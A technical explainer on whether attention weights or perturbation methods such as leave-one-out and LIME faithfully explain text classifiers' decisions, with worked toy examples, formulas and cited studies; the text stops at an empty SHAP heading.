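# Attention Weights and Perturbation Methods as Explanations of Text Classifiers

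## Explaining one decision of a text classifier

A text classifier is a model that assigns a label to a piece of text, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review, or a topic to a news article. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which return a label and a probability but no reasons. An explanation of a single decision is meant to supply those reasons, usually as an attribution, which gives each word a score for its part in the decision. Some methods take these scores from inside the model, most often from its attention weights, which are the numbers the model uses to average information from different words. Other methods remove or replace words and record how the output changes, without using the model's internals.

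*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) examines a classifier's decision on a film review. The reviewer describes wondering, fifteen minutes into the film, whether to leave, sleep or keep watching, and finally calls it "a waste of time". The classifier scored the review 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Its attention weights peaked at *waste*, the word most people would pick to explain the score. Jain and Wallace then looked for other weights that would leave the output unchanged, and found a set that peaked at *was* and still gave 0.01. Treating attention weights as the explanation therefore gives two explanations of the same score, which point to different words.

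### The two classifiers behind most of the evidence

The dispute over attention weights has mostly run on one simple design, as Bastings and Filippova observed in *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020): a BiLSTM (bidirectional long short-term memory network) with a single attention layer on top. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each. An encoder then turns these into new vectors that carry information from the surrounding text. A BiLSTM does this by passing over the tokens one at a time, once from left to right and once from right to left. At each position $t$ it combines what it has accumulated from both directions into a vector $\mathbf{h}_t$, so the vector at *waste* also holds traces of its neighbours. The attention layer scores each position, turns the scores into weights and takes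 a weighted average:

$$e_t = \mathbf{v}^\top \tanh(W\mathbf{h}_t), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\exp(e_t)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}\exp(e_k)}, \qquad \mathbf{h}_\alpha = \sum_{t=1}^{n}\alpha_t\,\mathbf{h}_t$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens, $e_t$ is the score of token $t$, and the model learns the matrix $W$ and the vector $\mathbf{v}$ in training. The function $\tanh$ maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. The middle formula, the softmax, makes all the weights positive and their sum 1. For example, three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0 get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The attention weight is $\alpha_t$, and the vector it multiplies, in this case $\mathbf{h}_t$, is the value vector. An output layer with parameters $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ turns the average $\mathbf{h}_\alpha$ into a prediction, $\hat{y} = \sigma(\boldsymbol{\theta}\cdot\mathbf{h}_\alpha)$, where $\sigma$ converts a number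 into a probability.

The weight at *waste* therefore belongs to a vector that mixes several words. Jain and Wallace also built a version without the BiLSTM, in which each vector depends only on its own token. This version is a good control because each attention weight in it applies to a single word.

The other common design is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced in *BERT* (2018). It is a transformer, a network in which every token gathers information directly from every other token, layer after layer. BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, so it breaks rare words into pieces, and it places a special classification token, CLS, in front of every text. Each layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel. Within a head every token has a query vector, a key vector and a value vector, and the head applies the formula from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the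 paper that introduced the transformer:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values of the tokens, and $d_k$ is the length of a key vector. The entries of $QK^\top$ measure how well each query matches each key. Row $i$ of the softmax holds the weights for token $i$'s average of all the value vectors. This is the same kind of weighted average as in the BiLSTM, except that each token gets its own average.

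The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and the larger one has 24 layers with 16 each. For a text of 179 tokens, the average length of the long film reviews in Jain and Wallace's data, the BiLSTM classifier produces 179 attention weights and the smaller BERT produces about 4.6 million. Getting one score per word from BERT therefore requires choosing how to combine heads and layers.

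BERT classifies a text using only the CLS token's vector from the last layer. An added layer multiplies that vector by a matrix with one row per label and applies a softmax. Devlin and colleagues first pre-trained the model on books and Wikipedia, largely by having it predict tokens they had replaced with a mask token, and then fine-tuned all its parameters on labelled examples. The larger version reached 94.9% accuracy on a standard sentiment test that uses sentences from film reviews.

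People now also classify text by giving a large language model a prompt that lists the labels, and the model writes one of them. Whether this can replace fine-tuned classifiers is still in dispute, according to *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026). In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025), prompted models matched or beat a fine-tuned BERT-type model on sentiment but mostly trailed such models on genre and topic. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared BERT-type encoders with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four English datasets. The encoders did as well or better, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay. Both prompted models now have much stronger successors, so the accuracy result may no longer hold. In any case, most of the evidence on attention weights and perturbation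 comes from recurrent networks and BERT-type encoders.

### What each method needs from the model

Model-specific methods use quantities inside the model and so depend on how it works, while model-agnostic methods need only inputs and outputs. Attention weights are internal activations, numbers the model computes during one ordinary run on a text (a forward pass). Gradients also need a backward pass, which traces the output back through the network to calculate how it would respond to small changes. Perturbation-based methods only run the model again on altered text. The simplest, leave-one-out, scores a token by the change in output when only that token is removed. LIME fits a small linear model to the outputs on many altered copies, and SHAP estimates each token's average contribution over subsets of the other tokens.

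| Method | Access | Work for a text of *n* tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Internal activations | One forward pass |
| Gradient, gradient times input | Derivatives of the output | One forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | Derivatives of the output | Typically 20 to 300 gradient computations |
| Leave-one-out | Outputs only | *n* + 1 forward passes |
| LIME, SHAP | Outputs only | Many forward passes on altered copies |

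Access to the model often determines the choice of method before quality is considered. Commercial interfaces to large language models give users neither gradients nor attention weights, as *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) points out. Perturbation still works there because it needs only outputs, but its scores usually come from changes in a probability, and Valdes Gonzalez notes that these interfaces typically return only a label or a provider-specific substitute for a probability. With only a label, removing *waste* either changes the label or has no visible effect. A model-agnostic method also cannot use whatever information the attention weights do contain, which *Learning to Explain* (2026) counts among the limitations of LIME and SHAP.

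Usage of the term "model-specific" varies. In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) reserve it for methods that suit only one architecture. Under this definition, attention is model-specific but gradients are not, since nearly every neural network has gradients. The wider definition covers both because both require access to the model's internals.

Explanations are also either built-in or post-hoc. Attention weights are built in because the model computes them to make its prediction. Gradients, leave-one-out, LIME and SHAP are post-hoc because a user applies them to a finished model that wasn't designed to be explained. Post-hoc methods may be model-specific, as gradients are, or model-agnostic (Saha, Majumdar and Mitra, *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, 2022). In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi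 and Goldberg advise against trusting an explanation more just because it is built in. They treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that someone must verify with the same tests used for post-hoc methods.

Explanations can also be local, concerning one decision, or global, concerning the model as a whole. Attention can provide either kind. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) describes work that found heads in BERT linking verbs to their objects, which is a global finding about what the model has learned. It does not explain why a classifier labelled a particular review negative, and the dispute over attention is about local questions like this one.

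### Gradient-based scores

Researchers often judge attention weights by comparing them with gradient-based scores, so the formulas matter. Write $f_c(\mathbf{x})$ for the model's output for label $c$, and $\mathbf{x}_i$ for the input vector of token $i$. The gradient $\nabla_{\mathbf{x}_i} f_c(\mathbf{x})$ collects the rates at which the output changes as each number in that vector changes. In effect it is a perturbation-based score for an infinitely small perturbation, as *Interpreto* (2025), a paper on a software library for explanations, remarks. Two scores follow directly:

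$$\text{gradient:}\;\; \lVert \nabla_{\mathbf{x}_i} f_c(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_2 \qquad\qquad \text{gradient times input:}\;\; \nabla_{\mathbf{x}_i} f_c(\mathbf{x})\cdot \mathbf{x}_i$$

The first is the length of the gradient. It measures what Bastings and Filippova call sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if the token's vector changed. The second also uses the token's actual vector to estimate how much the token contributed. This estimate is negative when the token counts against the label.

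Both fail where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a function of one variable that rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays flat from there on. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, although it is the only thing that could have raised the output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a neutral baseline $\mathbf{b}$ to the actual input:

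$$\text{IG}_i = (\mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{b}_i)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla_{\mathbf{x}_i} f_c\big(\mathbf{b}+a(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b})\big)\,da$$

Here $a$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its average is one half. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the full rise in the output. In general, the scores of all the tokens add up to the difference between the classifier's output for the input and its output for the baseline. The user has to choose the baseline, which for text may be a set of all-zero vectors or a row of mask tokens, and the choice can change the scores.

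### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg define an explanation's faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and its plausibility as how convincing it is to people. Suppose the negative reviews in a collection of film reviews happen to contain more numerals, and a classifier has learned this pattern. It labels the review above negative because of the *15* in "15 minutes" and the *5* in "5 years old". An attribution that highlights *waste* would be plausible but unfaithful. One that highlights *15* and *5* would be faithful, but most readers would think it was a malfunction. It would still be far more useful to the developer, because it would show that the classifier had learned to rely on an irrelevant feature.

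Mistaking a convincing explanation for an accurate one can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation shows how the model reached that prediction. The worst case may be an explanation that is convincing but wrong about how the model reached it.

Testing whether people work better with the explanations also does not show whether the explanations are faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with this system because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, even though every importance score would be false.

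They also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation loses information because it simplifies, so a determined critic will always find some input on which it fails. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

### Why nobody can look up the right answer

Faithfulness is hard to measure even for someone who holds the model and can inspect every parameter and intermediate number, because there is more than one defensible way to turn a hundred million parameters into a score for each word. Sundararajan and colleagues give a small example in which the output is the smaller of two inputs. Both inputs have a baseline of 0, and their actual values are 1 and 3, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one all the way from the baseline to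 the actual values. The Shapley value, which SHAP estimates, splits the credit equally, because raising either input alone leaves the output at 0. The two methods disagree even though the function is fully known, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue more generally in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method rests on assumptions, such as what it means for a word to be absent, and that its scores have meaning only relative to those assumptions. The problem also arises outside toy functions, because words in a sentence often interact, as *not* and *good* do in "not good".

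Attributions for a real classifier are also hard to check. If one ranks *was* highest, either the method has failed or the model did rely on *was*, and the attribution alone does not show which. Sundararajan and colleagues found that every empirical test they could think of had this problem, and that in tests which alter the input, the output may also change simply because the altered input is unlike anything in the training data. Human judgement cannot settle the question either because, as Jacovi and Goldberg remark, people who already understood the model would not need the explanation.

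Researchers test faithfulness indirectly, through proxies that rest on different assumptions (Sun, 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*). Comparing attention weights with gradient-based scores assumes that the gradients are reliable. Researchers can also substitute different attention weights and check whether the prediction changes, but the altered model is no longer quite the one that made the decision. Deleting the top-ranked words assumes that a classifier treats a review with missing words much as it treats a whole one. Planting a signal word in the training texts comes closest to providing a known correct explanation, but only for a classifier that has learned to use that word, and real reviews seldom depend on a single word.

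## How attention weights are turned into an explanation

Attention weights are easy to turn into an explanation when the classifier has a single attention layer. The user runs the classifier on the text, reads off the weight $\alpha_t$ of each token and shades each word in proportion to its weight. Readers of the resulting heatmap take the darkest word to be the main reason for the decision.

A very small classifier is enough to show how this can go wrong. It has one attention head and no position information, so each token's vector depends only on the token itself. The text has three tokens, *film*, *wonderful* and *dull*. Their unnormalised attention, meaning the exponentials $\exp(e_t)$ before the softmax divides them by their sum, is 5, 3 and 2, which gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The output layer turns each token's value vector into a single number: 0 for *film*, +2 for *wonderful*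 and −1 for *dull*. The score of the text is the weighted average of these numbers:

$$0.5\cdot 0 \;+\; 0.3\cdot 2 \;+\; 0.2\cdot(-1) \;=\; 0.4$$

The classifier labels the text "positive" because the score is above zero. *Film* has the largest attention weight, even though its term in the sum is zero. The weight of *dull* is above zero, like that of every other token, so the heatmap does not show that *dull* counted against the label. The three weights are also the same whether a user wants to see the evidence for "positive" or for "negative".

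### From 144 matrices to one score per word

In BERT, the user first has to decide which weights to read, since even the smaller version has 144 attention matrices. The usual first step is to keep only the row of the CLS token, whose vector goes to the output layer. Bhan, Achache and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Attention Interpretability Through Human-Grounded Experimental Protocol*, took this row from the last layer, on the grounds that deeper layers hold more abstract information, and averaged it over the heads:

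$$s_t=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}A^{(L,h)}_{\text{CLS},\,t}$$

Here $A^{(L,h)}$ is the attention matrix of head $h$ in the last layer $L$, $H$ is the number of heads, and $s_t$ is the score of token $t$.

Another common choice is the maximum over the heads, $\max_h A^{(L,h)}_{\text{CLS},t}$, which can rank the tokens differently from the mean. Suppose the small classifier had a second head with weights of 0.1 for *film* and 0.45 for each of the other two tokens. The means over the two heads would be 0.3, 0.375 and 0.325, so *film* would rank last, but it would rank first by the maxima, which would be 0.5, 0.45 and 0.45. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) applies seven explanation methods to one decision of a sentiment classifier. All seven marked *questionable* as highly significant, but the mean and the maximum of the attention weights both ranked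 *popular* first, while LIME and four gradient-based scores did not.

Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022), in *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*, set out the full range of options. A user can average the heads, multiply them or pick one, and can do the same with the layers. From the combined matrix the user can then take the CLS row, the CLS column (the weights that the other tokens give to CLS), or the mean or maximum of every column. With $H$ heads and $M$ layers this makes

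$$(2+H)\times(2+M)\times 4$$

possible explanations of one decision, or 784 for the smaller BERT. Some of them are hard to defend. In the last layer only the CLS row can affect the decision, because the output layer discards the vectors of all other tokens. Apart from a single entry, the CLS column of that layer consists of numbers with no effect on the output.

No combination was best for every text. For each text, Mylonas and colleagues looked for the combination that agreed best with the words people had marked as reasons for the label. The best combination included the mean over heads in 27% of cases, the mean over layers in 36% and the CLS row in 43%. They proposed a search that picks a combination for each text separately. It replaces the tokens one at a time and prefers the explanation whose top-ranked tokens change the output most. The standard combination uses both means and the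 CLS row. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, this combination gave BERT an average score of 0.246 on the replacement test, and the search raised it to 0.636. Some gain was certain because the search uses the same test to choose a combination. Agreement with the human-marked words rose less, from 0.411 to 0.500, and on film reviews it rose only from 0.176 to 0.188.

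The search also loses the main practical advantage of attention, that the weights take almost no time to obtain. On film reviews averaging 388 tokens, Mylonas and colleagues needed about 0.01 seconds to read a fixed combination, 3.5 seconds for integrated gradients, 27 seconds for LIME and 132 seconds for the search.

### Tracing weights back to the words: rollout and flow

Averaging over layers ignores that the layers work in sequence. Every transformer layer mixes information across positions, as a BiLSTM does, so by the last layer a weight on the position of *waste* is hardly a weight on the word itself. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, saw this effect in a six-layer transformer they trained to predict whether the next verb is singular or plural. In the examples they plotted, the weights were almost uniform above the third layer, whichever word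 the answer depended on.

Their first remedy, attention rollout, follows the weights down through the layers to the input. It has to allow for residual connections, which add the input of each attention step to its output, so that every position keeps a copy of its own vector. Rollout represents this copy by an identity matrix $I$:

$$A^{(l)}=0.5\,W^{(l)}+0.5\,I, \qquad \tilde{A}^{(l)}=A^{(l)}\,\tilde{A}^{(l-1)}$$

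$W^{(l)}$ is the attention matrix of layer $l$, averaged over its heads, and $\tilde{A}^{(l)}$ is the rollout up to that layer, starting from $\tilde{A}^{(1)}=A^{(1)}$. The matrix product multiplies the weights along each path from a position in layer $l$ down to an input token and sums over the paths. For example, a two-layer model might classify a review that contains "not a waste". In the second layer, CLS gives 0.6 to the position of *waste*, and in the first layer, that position gives 0.7 to *not*. After halving, these weights are 0.3 and 0.35, so this path passes $0.3\times0.35=0.105$ of the credit to *not*. The raw second-layer weights would have assigned all of this credit to *waste*.

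The second remedy, attention flow, treats the weights as capacities, like the widths of pipes, and calculates the largest amount that could flow from CLS to each input token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows, which is 0.3 in the example. Paths that share a pipe also share its capacity, so their amounts cannot simply be added, which makes flow much slower to compute than rollout. For $n$ tokens and $d$ layers, Abnar and Zuidema put the work at the order of $dn^2$ for rollout and $d^2n^4$ for flow, so doubling the length of the text multiplies the work by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow.

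Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow by replacing each token in turn with an "unknown" token and recording the change in the probability of the correct answer. The last layer's raw weights had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with these changes, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. This large improvement was on the verb task, where one noun usually determines the answer. Rollout and flow barely helped on sentiment classification, the kind of task that most of the dispute is about. There, they used a smaller relative of BERT, fine-tuned on film-review sentences, and compared the scores with gradients on 100 examples. The correlations were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

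One likely reason is that rollout leaves out most of what a transformer computes. It assumes an equal split between a position's own vector and the incoming average, regardless of the two vectors' lengths. It also ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward networks that transform each position between attention steps. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats the result as describing propagation through the attention weights and warns against reading it as the exact path of the model's internal vectors. In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) found that rollout often highlights irrelevant tokens. They note that it does not distinguish support from opposition, so contributions that should cancel add up instead. The three-token example has only one layer, so there is nothing to trace, and both rollout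 and flow still put *film* first.

### Weighting by the size of the value vector

The trouble with *film* is that a large weight multiplies a value of zero. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, correct for this by measuring the whole product. They write the output of a head at position $i$ as a sum with one term per token:

$$\mathbf{y}_i=\sum_{j}\alpha_{i,j}\,f(\mathbf{x}_j), \qquad f(\mathbf{x})=(\mathbf{x}W^V+\mathbf{b}^V)\,W^O$$

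In this formula, $\mathbf{x}_j$ is the vector of token $j as it enters the layer, $W^V$ and $\mathbf{b}^V$ turn it into a value vector, and $W^O$ maps that vector back to the model's full width. The score of token $j$ is the length of its term, $\lVert\alpha_{i,j}f(\mathbf{x}_j)\rVert$. A token gets a high score only if its weight $\alpha_{i,j}$ and its transformed vector $f(\mathbf{x}_j)$ are both sizeable.

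Kobayashi and colleagues applied this to BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. The attention weights were very large for CLS, for the separator token SEP, which marks the end of a passage, and for full stops and commas. The terms of these tokens were generally small because the large weights were multiplied by short vectors. For SEP, the rank correlation between the weight and the length of $f(\mathbf{x})$ was −0.69. For ordinary tokens it was −0.06, so their weights do not indicate how long their vectors are.

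They found a similar pattern for common words. The rarer a word was in BERT's training text, the longer its vector tended to be (rank correlation 0.75), while the attention weights were almost unrelated to frequency (0.06). BERT therefore reduces the influence of words such as *the* mainly through the length of their vectors, which a heatmap of the weights doesn't show. In a German–English translation model, vector lengths also matched source words to their translations more accurately than the weights did, judged against a human reference.

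However, length doesn't show whether a token counts for or against a label. In the three-token example, the method moves *film* from first place to last, but *dull* still looks like a reason for the positive label. The scores also describe the output of only one attention step, which later layers may amplify or cancel.

### Sign and class: attention times gradient

Skipping the softmax and using the raw scores $e_t$ allows negative scores, but their signs mean nothing, because adding the same number to every raw score leaves all the weights unchanged. In the three-token example, the raw scores are about 1.61, 1.10 and 0.69, all positive, including the one for *dull*. Subtracting 2 from each would make all three negative and leave the output at 0.4. This is why the approach failed when Mylonas and colleagues tried it with the standard recipe for BERT. It came last of ten methods on every dataset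 in their replacement test, which also checks signs.

Information about direction has to come from the rest of the model, and gradients supply it. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, multiply each attention weight by the rate at which the output for a chosen class changes with that weight:

$$\bar{A}=\mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A\odot A)^{+}\big], \qquad R\leftarrow R+\bar{A}\,R$$

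$A$ holds the attention weights of one layer, $\nabla A$ holds the gradients of the class output with respect to those weights, and $\odot$ multiplies the two entry by entry. The plus sign sets negative products to zero, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over the heads. The matrix $R$ starts as the identity, and each layer updates it in turn, much as in rollout. The CLS row of the final $R$ gives the score of each token. Because the weights are multiplied by their gradients before averaging, a head that has little effect on the chosen class also has little effect on the explanation.

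In the three-token example the gradient with respect to each weight is simply the token's value, so it is 0, +2 and −1. If the score for "negative" is the same number with its sign reversed, the gradients for that class are 0, −2 and +1. The methods then compare as follows:

| Score | *film* | *wonderful* | *dull* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Weight times size of value | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
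| Attention times gradient, "positive" | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Attention times gradient, "negative" | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

Only attention times gradient gives different scores for the two classes. But these scores are never negative, so a user who wants to see what counted against a label has to look at the scores for the other label.

The 2020 paper used a more elaborate version that replaces $A$ in the product with relevance scores, which pass backward from the output through every layer while their total stays constant. In a test on film reviews, Chefer and colleagues compared the 10 to 80 top-ranked tokens from a fine-tuned BERT with passages that people had marked as reasons. Their method beat raw attention and rollout at every cut-off, but this test measures plausibility, not faithfulness. In their image tests, using only the last layer lowered their method's pixel accuracy from 79.7% to 78.3%,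 while rollout through all the layers reached 73.5%. Tracing the layers therefore seems to matter less than using gradients and relevance scores.

These methods need more computation than a single forward pass, and much of their information comes from outside the attention weights. Bastings and Filippova ask why anyone would start from attention when one line of code gives the gradient of the output with respect to the input words.

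### Attention sinks in current language models

The large weights on separators and punctuation in BERT are an early example of what researchers now call an attention sink, a token that receives a lot of attention but carries little information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 studies of the phenomenon. In BERT, early heads put much of their weight on CLS, middle heads on SEP and late heads on punctuation. In Llama and other widely used language models, the first token, usually a marker for the beginning of the text, gets the largest weight in 98% of heads.

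The most common explanation for attention sinks is the softmax. It makes the weights of every head sum to 1 even when the text contains nothing relevant to that head, so the surplus weight has to go to some token. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, show this in a head of Google's Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head puts its weight there. Otherwise it puts the weight on the start marker, whose value vector is the shortest of all, so the head adds almost nothing to the result. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports that the sink token's value vectors also vary much less than those of other tokens.

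Sinks are stronger in larger models. Barbero and colleagues counted the heads that give the first token at least 0.8 of their weight on average. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, this was 46% of heads in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. In small models they trained themselves, sinks were almost absent when the training texts were 128 tokens long and common when the texts were longer. They argue that sinks keep a deep model from mixing its tokens so much that they all look alike. When they changed one word of a prompt for Gemma, such as *greatest* to *best*, the change spread much further through the model without the start marker.

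It is less clear whether a model needs sinks. Barbero and colleagues consider them necessary for learning from long texts, and *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that a model reading a continuous stream of text breaks down if the first few tokens drop out of its memory. But that only shows that a model trained with sinks depends on them. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a standard model that gave the first token 46.7% of its attention on average and 83% in one layer. When they added a gate, a set of learned factors between 0 and 1 that multiply the output of each head, the average fell to 4.8% and the model performed slightly better. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, also suppressed sinks without harming language modelling. A head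 apparently needs some way to contribute nothing, and standard attention provides the sink for that purpose.

Researchers also disagree about whether sinks carry any information. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, cites recent work arguing that the sink encodes structured, global information and shapes the output. In a model that reads from left to right, each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens. A start marker has no tokens before it, so its vector is the same for every text. That vector may well affect the output, but it contains no information from the review and so cannot distinguish a negative review from a positive one.

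Attention sinks can severely distort a heatmap. When a language model classifies a review by writing the label, the label comes from the last token's vector, so that token's row replaces the CLS row. If the start marker holds 80% of the row, the 179 tokens of an average long review share the remaining 20%, or about 0.1% each. A user can leave out the special tokens, as Chefer and colleagues do, and rescale the remaining weights, but sinks can also form on punctuation and real words. When Barbero and colleagues trained models without a start marker, the sink formed on whatever token came first, so a heatmap from such a model would shade the opening word of almost any review.

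Models with gates produce cleaner heatmaps, but not necessarily more faithful ones. The gate acts after the weighted average, so a head can put most of its weight on the word *waste* while the gate reduces the head's output to almost nothing. The attention weights are the same whether or not the gate does this. Anyone interpreting them in a gated model therefore has to look at the gate as well, just as Kobayashi and colleagues had to include the value vectors in BERT.

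### What the weights measure, and who can read them

An attention weight describes exactly, but only, how one head in one layer mixed the vectors it received. In the three-token example, half of the weighted average came from the vector of *film*. Bastings and Filippova point out that in larger models, too, the weights describe one point in the computation, while gradient-based scores usually cover the whole path from the words to the output. The weights may be enough for someone studying a particular head. Those of the apostrophe head in Gemma, for example, correctly show when it acts and when it is inactive. To conclude from the weights why a model labelled a review negative, a user would also need to know what the vectors contained, how large they were, and what the later layers did with the result.

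Attention weights are often hard or impossible to obtain. Commercial interfaces don't expose them. Open models often run on fast attention code such as FlashAttention, which computes the weighted averages block by block and never stores the full matrix, so reading the weights means switching to a slower implementation. This is practical for a film review in BERT, but for a text of 100,000 tokens, a single head's matrix has 10 billion entries.

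## How perturbation-based explanations work

Perturbation-based methods need only the classifier's outputs, so they work without access to its internals. They differ in how they alter the text and in how they turn the resulting outputs into an explanation.

The three-token classifier is small enough to run on every possible partial text. When a token is removed, the softmax divides all the attention among the remaining tokens. Without *film*, for example, the unnormalised attention of 3 for *wonderful* and 2 for *dull* becomes weights of 0.6 and 0.4, so the score is $0.6\cdot 2+0.4\cdot(-1)=0.8$. An empty text has no tokens to average, so its score here is 0 by convention.

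| Tokens kept | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| *film* | 0 |
| *wonderful* | 2 |
| *dull* | −1 |
| *film*, *wonderful* | 0.75 |
| *film*, *dull* | −0.29 |
| *wonderful*, *dull* | 0.80 |
| all three | 0.40 |

### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out compares the whole text with each text that lacks one token:

$$s_i=f(\mathbf{x})-f(\mathbf{x}_{\setminus i})$$

Here $f(\mathbf{x})$ is the output for the whole text and $f(\mathbf{x}_{\setminus i})$ is the output without token $i$. *Film* scores 0.40 − 0.80 = −0.40, *wonderful* scores 0.40 + 0.29 = +0.69, and *dull* scores 0.40 − 0.75 = −0.35.

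*Film* has a negative score even though its value is 0 and it adds nothing to the weighted average. It receives half of the attention, which would otherwise go to the other two tokens. Those tokens are positive on balance, so removing *film* doubles the classifier's score. The minus sign does not mean that the classifier has learned to treat *film* as a negative word. In a text with only *film* and *dull*, removing *film* would lower the classifier's score from −0.29 to −1, so *film* would score +0.71.

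The −0.40 therefore measures the difference that the presence of *film* made, which neither its attention weight of 0.5 nor its weighted value of 0 does. People who ask about a decision usually want to know this difference.

The method works badly when words duplicate each other. If a review calls a film both *dreadful* and *awful*, either word may be enough for the label "negative". Removing only one changes almost nothing, so both score close to zero, although together they decide the label. Detecting their joint effect requires removing several words at once.

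### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) does this at random and many times over. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it as a way to approximate any classifier by a simple model that only has to be right for texts close to the one in question. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out what the published code does with a text of $d$ distinct words:

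1. It picks a random number $s$ between 1 and $d$ and removes that many randomly chosen words. If a word occurs several times, every occurrence goes.
2. It runs the classifier on the altered copy and records the probability of the label.
3. It gives the copy a weight, which is smaller the more words are missing.
4. After 5,000 copies, it fits a linear model that predicts the recorded probability from which words are present. The coefficients of this model are the scores.

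The weight of a copy and the fit are

$$\pi=\exp\left(-\frac{\big(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\,\big)^2}{2\nu^2}\right), \qquad \hat{\boldsymbol\beta}=\arg\min_{\boldsymbol\beta}\;\sum_{j}\pi_j\big(y_j-\boldsymbol\beta^\top\mathbf{z}_j\big)^2+\lambda\lVert\boldsymbol\beta\rVert^2$$

In the fit, $y_j$ is the output for copy $j$, and $\mathbf{z}_j$ has a 1 for each word present, a 0 for each word missing and a constant 1 for the intercept. The term with $\lambda$ is a ridge penalty, which discourages large coefficients and has little effect with 5,000 copies. The kernel width $\nu$ determines how quickly a copy's weight falls as words are removed. At the default of 0.25, a copy missing half its words has a weight of 0.50, and one missing nine words in ten has a weight of 0.02.

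A simplified version of LIME can use all eight partial texts of the three-token text, weighted equally. Each token's coefficient is then the average score of the four texts that contain it, minus the average score of the four that don't. For *film* this is 0.22 − 0.45 = −0.23. The coefficient for *wonderful* is +1.31, and the remaining token's is −0.71. The fitted model only approximates the classifier, predicting 0.52 for the whole text, where the classifier gives 0.40, and 1.46 for *wonderful* alone, where the classifier gives 2. With LIME's default sampling and kernel width, the three coefficients are about −0.28, +1.03 and −0.48, in the same order.

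The kernel width, which controls how the altered copies are weighted, can change whether a word counts for or against a label. When Mardaoui and Garreau explained one decision with a range of widths, the word *came* counted against the label at a width of about 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width. A user can at least check how well the linear model reproduces the classifier's outputs on the altered copies, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing this measure of fit alongside the explanation.

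"Why Should I Trust You?" uses LIME to expose a flaw in a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier was right 94% of the time on messages it had not seen in training, but LIME's explanation of one decision pointed to the header words *Posting*, *Host* and *Re*. *Posting* occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the class "Atheism". The accuracy figure alone would have suggested that the classifier worked, but it would probably have failed on messages from other sources.

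### SHAP

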